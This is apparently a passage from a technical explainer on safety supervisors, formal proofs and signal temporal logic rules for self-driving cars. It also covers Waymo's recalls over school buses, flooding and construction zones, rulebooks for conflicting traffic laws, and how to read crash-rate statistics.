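In 221 of the simulated crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had braked fully, which the theorem rules out. This happened because the simulator computes motion in short time steps. If a simulator keeps the speed constant for a tenth of a second at a time, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s stops after 91.5 m instead of 90 m. With finer steps, the crashes that full braking could not prevent disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network caused remained.

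### How often a supervisor intervenes

*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a supervisor overrode the case study's own agents. Prebet and colleagues do not report this for their monitor and network. The supervisor calculates the RSS distance at every decision and orders the car to slow down if the gap is smaller than that. One version uses a fixed worst-case distance instead, computed as if the car were at top speed behind a stationary vehicle. Another also orders the car to speed up when the gap is much larger than necessary.

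For each road layout, the case study includes an ordinary agent and an adversarial one that was rewarded for crashing. The table shows the results for one lane and one decision per second. Each row covers 50 runs of up to 100 seconds.

| Agent | Supervisor's rule | Decisions changed | Average distance | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | – | 0.97 km | 0 |
| Ordinary | worst-case distance | 14.7% | 0.08 km | 0 |
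| Ordinary | RSS distance | 21.1% | 0.89 km | 0 |
| Ordinary | RSS distance, plus speeding up | 40.3% | 1.44 km | 0 |
| Adversarial | none | – | 0.08 km | 50 |
| Adversarial | worst-case distance | 63.0% | 1.34 km | 0 |
| Adversarial | RSS distance | 51.0% | 1.47 km | 0 |
| Adversarial | RSS distance, plus speeding up | 51.0% | 1.47 km | 0 |

A low intervention rate is not necessarily a good sign. When the ordinary agent detects no car ahead, it slows to a halt and the supervisor is inactive. Under the worst-case rule, the car soon fell far enough behind for this to happen, so it covered only 80 m and the supervisor made few corrections. Some of the interventions counted in the 40.3% are commands to speed up, which have nothing to do with safety. The adversarial agent keeps trying to accelerate, so the supervisor had to overrule about half of its decisions, yet under supervision it travelled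 further than the ordinary agent.

Across all layouts and decision rates, the car crashed 210 times in 400 runs without a supervisor and once in 800 runs with one. The single crash happened on a three-lane road. The simulator reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and these did not include the car in the agent's own lane until it was overtaking another vehicle. With two decisions per second, this setup produced no crashes in 100 runs.

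Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove that their supervisor follows its own rules, such as outputting "slower" whenever the gap is too small. The proof does not include the cars' motion, so it does not show that slowing down prevents a collision. The "slower" command also only lowers the target speed, so it can leave a car accelerating. The evidence that the supervisor prevents crashes comes from the simulations.

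### What the other teams could show

*Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking* (Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that also ranks the agent's actions and takes the best one that passes a test. At each decision, the software searches a model of the traffic for a way the time to collision could drop below two seconds before the next decision. Looking only one decision ahead keeps the search fast. The paper reports that the shield prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads with little loss of efficiency.

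However, this test does not guarantee that the car can still brake safely afterwards. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 25 m, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If the follower holds its speed for a second while the leader brakes fully, the gap shrinks to 21 m and the time to collision falls to 2.6 seconds, so holding speed passes the test. But the follower now needs 56 m to stop and has only about 51 m, including the distance the leader covers while stopping. If the leader keeps braking, a crash is unavoidable. The invariant of Prebet and colleagues would have ruled out holding speed.

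*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) uses statistical model checking, which estimates from many simulated runs how well a driving agent copes with disturbances. Unlike the dL proof, this method can account for how likely each disturbance is, but it yields an estimate rather than a guarantee for every run. The remaining solution models RSS in a process algebra, a notation for systems whose parts run at the same time.

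Of these approaches, the dL proof gives the strongest guarantee, though it covers the simplest road. Bombarda's and Tran's teams handled three lanes but relied on simulation to show that their rules work.

### When an assumption fails

This theorem and the monitor rely on correct measurements, as the RSS theorem does. In the state checked above, if the other car is travelling at 26 m/s but the sensors report 30 m/s, the monitor lets the car hold its speed, although the true margin of 29.75 m is slightly too small.

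Other road users can break the assumptions too. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, its deceleration far exceeds $b_{\max}$. The controlled car needs 112.5 m to stop at 4 m/s², so with a gap of 100 m it hits the wreck at 10 m/s. A car that cuts in 20 m ahead at 30 m/s makes the margin negative at once, as does a pedestrian who steps onto the road 50 m ahead. In both cases the monitor would order the car to brake if it treated the newcomer as the car in front, but the proof no longer guarantees that braking is enough.

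ModelPlex can also generate a model monitor, which compares the car's measured motion with the equations in the proof. If the car brakes from 30 m/s at 4 m/s² or more, its speed should be at most 28 m/s after half a second. If it is still 29 m/s, the brakes are delivering only 2 m/s², perhaps because of ice, and the assumption about $b_{\min}$ has failed. Similarly, a car ahead that slows from 30 to 25 m/s in half a second is braking at 10 m/s², which is more than $b_{\max}$. The monitor detects such failures only after they have begun, which may be too late to avoid a crash. It also cannot detect a vehicle that never appears in the measurements.

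It is less clear what the car should do after the alarm. In Justified Speculative Control, the shield then lifts its restrictions, because the proof no longer identifies the safe actions. A refined version rewards the network for bringing the observed motion back in line with the model. Fulton and Platzer report that this quickly returned the agent to familiar conditions in experiments, but this is not guaranteed. They also describe a method that starts with several models, such as one for each kind of road surface, and permits only actions that are safe under every model the measurements have not ruled out. This is safer if one of the models is right, but the car is more cautious until it has ruled out the others.

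Prebet and colleagues found that the highway-env simulator departed from their equations so often that a full model monitor would have disabled the shield in most situations. They replaced the monitor with a check that the current state lies inside the invariant, but had to relax the speed limits in that check because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above $V$.

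## Waymo's school-bus and flooded-road recalls

The proofs and supervisors for road cars described so far aim to prevent collisions. Traffic law also forbids many actions that usually don't cause a collision, so a car can break the law without violating the property "never collide". Two recalls by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, show how this happens. Waymo runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in more than ten US cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

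### Passing stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that folds out from its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation with this document.

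By 5 December, school officials had counted 20 illegal passes in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. In one Austin case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

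Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release that reached most cars in mid-September and changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. The software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. After the release, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update so that the software no longer prioritizes making way for the bus over staying stopped.

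The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions, and says the car's sensors were fully working while it passed a bus. But sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind the bus. If the child steps out just ahead, a moving car may not be able to stop in time. The law prevents this by requiring the car to stay stopped.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete.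 Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, a period that includes the summer holidays.

### Driving into a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, WPXI (2026) reports. On 4 April, another empty Waymo car in the city had ended up in high water.

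Waymo recalled 3,791 systems on 6 May. The filing describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for flooding on faster roads, and gives no reason for it. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is more likely. These restrictions make a car less likely to encounter a flooded road but do not change how it responds to one. Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

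### The missing properties

Let $B$ mean that a school bus within 50 m ahead is showing its stop signal, and let $v$ be the car's speed. The formula "always, if $B$ then $v = 0$" is too strict, because a moving car cannot stop at the instant the signal comes on. Signal temporal logic (STL) can allow it five seconds:

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\Bigl(\bigl(\square_{[0,5]}\,B\bigr)\ \rightarrow\ \lozenge_{[5,5]}\,(v = 0)\Bigr).$$

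In words, whenever the signal has been showing for five seconds, the car must be stationary at the end of them. A car that stops and then sets off too early violates this. However, a car that never brakes can satisfy it. At 15 m/s, the car is past the bus in about four seconds, after which the bus is no longer ahead and $B$ is false. A second formula closes this gap:

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ \neg\,(\text{signal on}\ \land\ \text{car passing the bus}).$$

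This needs an exception for a car that is already too close to stop in time. At 15 m/s, a car needs 14 m to stop even with hard braking at 8 m/s², so a car 10 m from the bus when the signal comes on cannot comply.

The rule for water is simpler. If $w$ is the depth of the water at the car's wheels and $w_{\max}$ the greatest depth it can cross, the requirement is

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\ (w \le w_{\max}).$$

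All of these are safety properties in the formal sense, although a car can violate them without a collision.

### Why a correct formula is not enough

The formulas are short because the hard part is contained in $B$ and $w$. People first have to agree on what $B$ means. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo about four kinds of passing: while a bus prepares to load or unload, while it does so, while it finishes, and at any time when the stop arm is out. A car that sets off just after the arm folds back, while the last child is still stepping clear, could count as a violation under the third description but not the fourth.

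The car must then recognise the situation. In the Atlanta case, Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

Asking a remote human agent does not always help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

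With that answer, $B$ is false, so the formula requires nothing. A monitor using the car's own information would have reported no violation, although the cameras on the bus recorded one. Programming the correct formula into the car would therefore not have prevented this incident.

A camera shows the surface of water but not its depth, so the software has to act on an estimate. It might, for example, stop the car when the probability that the water is too deep exceeds some threshold. Suppose that on fast roads, the water is too deep in only one of every 50 cases that exceed the threshold. A car that stops every time makes 49 needless stops for each necessary one, and each stop risks a rear-end collision. A higher threshold reduces needless stops but lets the car drive into deep water more often, much as relaxing an altitude alert delays real warnings.

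### Ranking rules that conflict

Researchers formalise traffic law clause by clause, building each formula from predicates such as "in the same lane" or "has priority". Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that some researchers use language models to translate the legal text. Many clauses need exceptions. For example, in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) require a safe distance to the car ahead unless that car cut in during the last two seconds.

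Joining all the clauses with "and" fails when two of them conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which advise a gap of 1 m when passing a parked car but forbid crossing a double white line. If the lane is 4 m wide, both cars are 1.8 m wide and the parked car is at the very edge of the lane, a passing car that stays in the lane can leave a gap of at most 0.4 m. To leave 1 m, it must cross the line by 0.6 m. Every way of passing violates the combined formula, so the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

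A rulebook solves this by ranking the rules. Each rule gives a driving plan a violation score, which is zero if the plan complies fully. One plan is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on a rule, it does better on a more important one. Two rules can rank equally or be unranked relative to each other.

Halder and colleagues put all their rules in a single order and work through a similar conflict, in which a broken-down car blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. They sort each violation into a few bands and compare five possible paths:

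| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stays in the lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 times the collision cost, plus 4 times the progress cost, plus the lane cost. The progress cost is at most 6 and the lane cost is at most 3, so a path without a collision scores at most 27. No gain in progress or lane keeping can therefore outweigh a collision. The planner only has to find the path with the lowest score, which here is overtaking and returning.

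The bands prevent tiny differences from determining the ranking. The third path makes slightly more progress than the second, so it would rank higher in a comparison of exact progress, however much longer it stayed out of the lane. But both paths fall into the same progress band, so the lane rule determines their order.

The result depends on the order. If staying in the lane ranked above progress, the fourth of the five paths would be best, and the car would wait behind the obstacle.

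The school-bus fault can be described in the same way, although Waymo's filing does not state that its software uses a rulebook. Staying stopped obeys the bus rule, but the software wrongly classified it as holding up the bus. Driving on breaks the bus rule but avoids holding up the bus. The update in effect ranked the bus rule first, so that error no longer matters. The mistake of 12 January is different. If the software classifies the bus's signals as off, driving on appears to break neither rule, so the software would choose it whichever rule ranks first.

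A third recall covered 3,871 Waymo systems after seven of the company's cars drove between cones into motorway lanes under construction on 18 May 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo changed the software for both ranking hazards and recognising construction zones.

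Even a correct order may not settle what to do when the outcome is uncertain. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a car travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. With the example's invented probabilities, someone steps into the road 0.1% of the time if the car holds its speed, and 1% of the time if it slows gently, because some pedestrians think it is giving way. Slowing gently therefore makes a collision ten times as likely, but reduces the impact speed from 15 m/s to about 13 m/s.

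If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car should hold its speed, since that breaks no other rule. Otherwise, it should brake to a stop or move 1 m sideways, depending on how far it may leave its lane. The rules are ranked the same way in both cases, but somebody also has to choose how much risk is acceptable.

### A planner with twelve rules

Halder and colleagues tested their planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 ranked rules. The rules include ones on collisions, ambulances, safe distances, lanes, giving way at junctions, speed limits, comfort and punctuality, but none concerns school buses or water. Staying in the lane ranks just above giving way at junctions, and a regulator might dispute that order.

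The planner took 0.38 seconds on average to find a path. The usual alternative, which optimises one rule at a time and keeps each result fixed while it optimises the next, took 4.9 seconds and found no usable path in 51.3% of the scenarios. When it did find one, the two methods produced paths of almost equal quality. Halder and colleagues compared their search algorithm with five others, and it found an equally good or better path in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on which algorithm it was compared with.

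The usual measure of a violation, its robustness value, ignores duration, so a car that has left its lane scores no better for returning quickly. Halder and colleagues also measure how long the violation lasts. When they used duration alone in a test with an ambulance, the simulated car left the road to make way and did not return.

The planner is not ready for a real car. The simulated car needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds, but the planner takes about twice that long on a workstation. It also assumes that other road users keep a constant velocity, which is a poor prediction for a child about to run across the road. Because the search tries a limited number of paths, it cannot guarantee finding the best one. Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or a verification system to approve any deliberate violation, with a collision-free emergency manoeuvre as the fallback.

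### Crashes per mile

Waymo says its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives the rates as 0.42 per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers, or roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 instead of 58. The figures include crashes that other people caused.

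Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police reports and distances driven in the same areas. It adjusts for location and road type, and excludes motorways. It applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. The comparison does not fully account for the time of day, and it hardly ever snows in the five areas. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

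The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, making Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. In Austin alone, however, its overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic.

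Critics cited by Infobae object that many human drivers have old cars, so the comparison may mainly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims suggest that this explains only a small part of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong, but it does not extend to the motorway construction zones of the third recall.

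### How a low crash rate can hide a broken rule

A crash rate is an average over all miles driven, so it can hide violations of a rule that applies to every encounter, such as stopping for a school bus. Driving two million miles a week at its present crash rate, Waymo's fleet would have about 70 injury crashes a year, compared with about 390 for human drivers over the same distance. If the cars also passed 500 signalling school buses a year, and one pass in 1,000 injured a child, this would add one injury every two years, too few to noticeably change the 82% reduction in injury crashes.

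The lack of collisions in the known incidents is also weak evidence that passing a bus is safe. If the 26 passes counted by December 2025 were independent, having no collisions among them would rule out only a collision risk above about 11% per pass, with 95% confidence.

A new fault also takes a long time to show up in an average over several years. The bus problem arrived with one software release and soon affected the whole fleet, but Waymo drove most of its 271 million miles with other releases. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

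Waymo's cars may still pass stopped buses less often than people do. In the 12 January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Testing Waymo's claim requires knowing how many stopped buses its cars encounter and how many they pass, and NHTSA has asked the company for both numbers.
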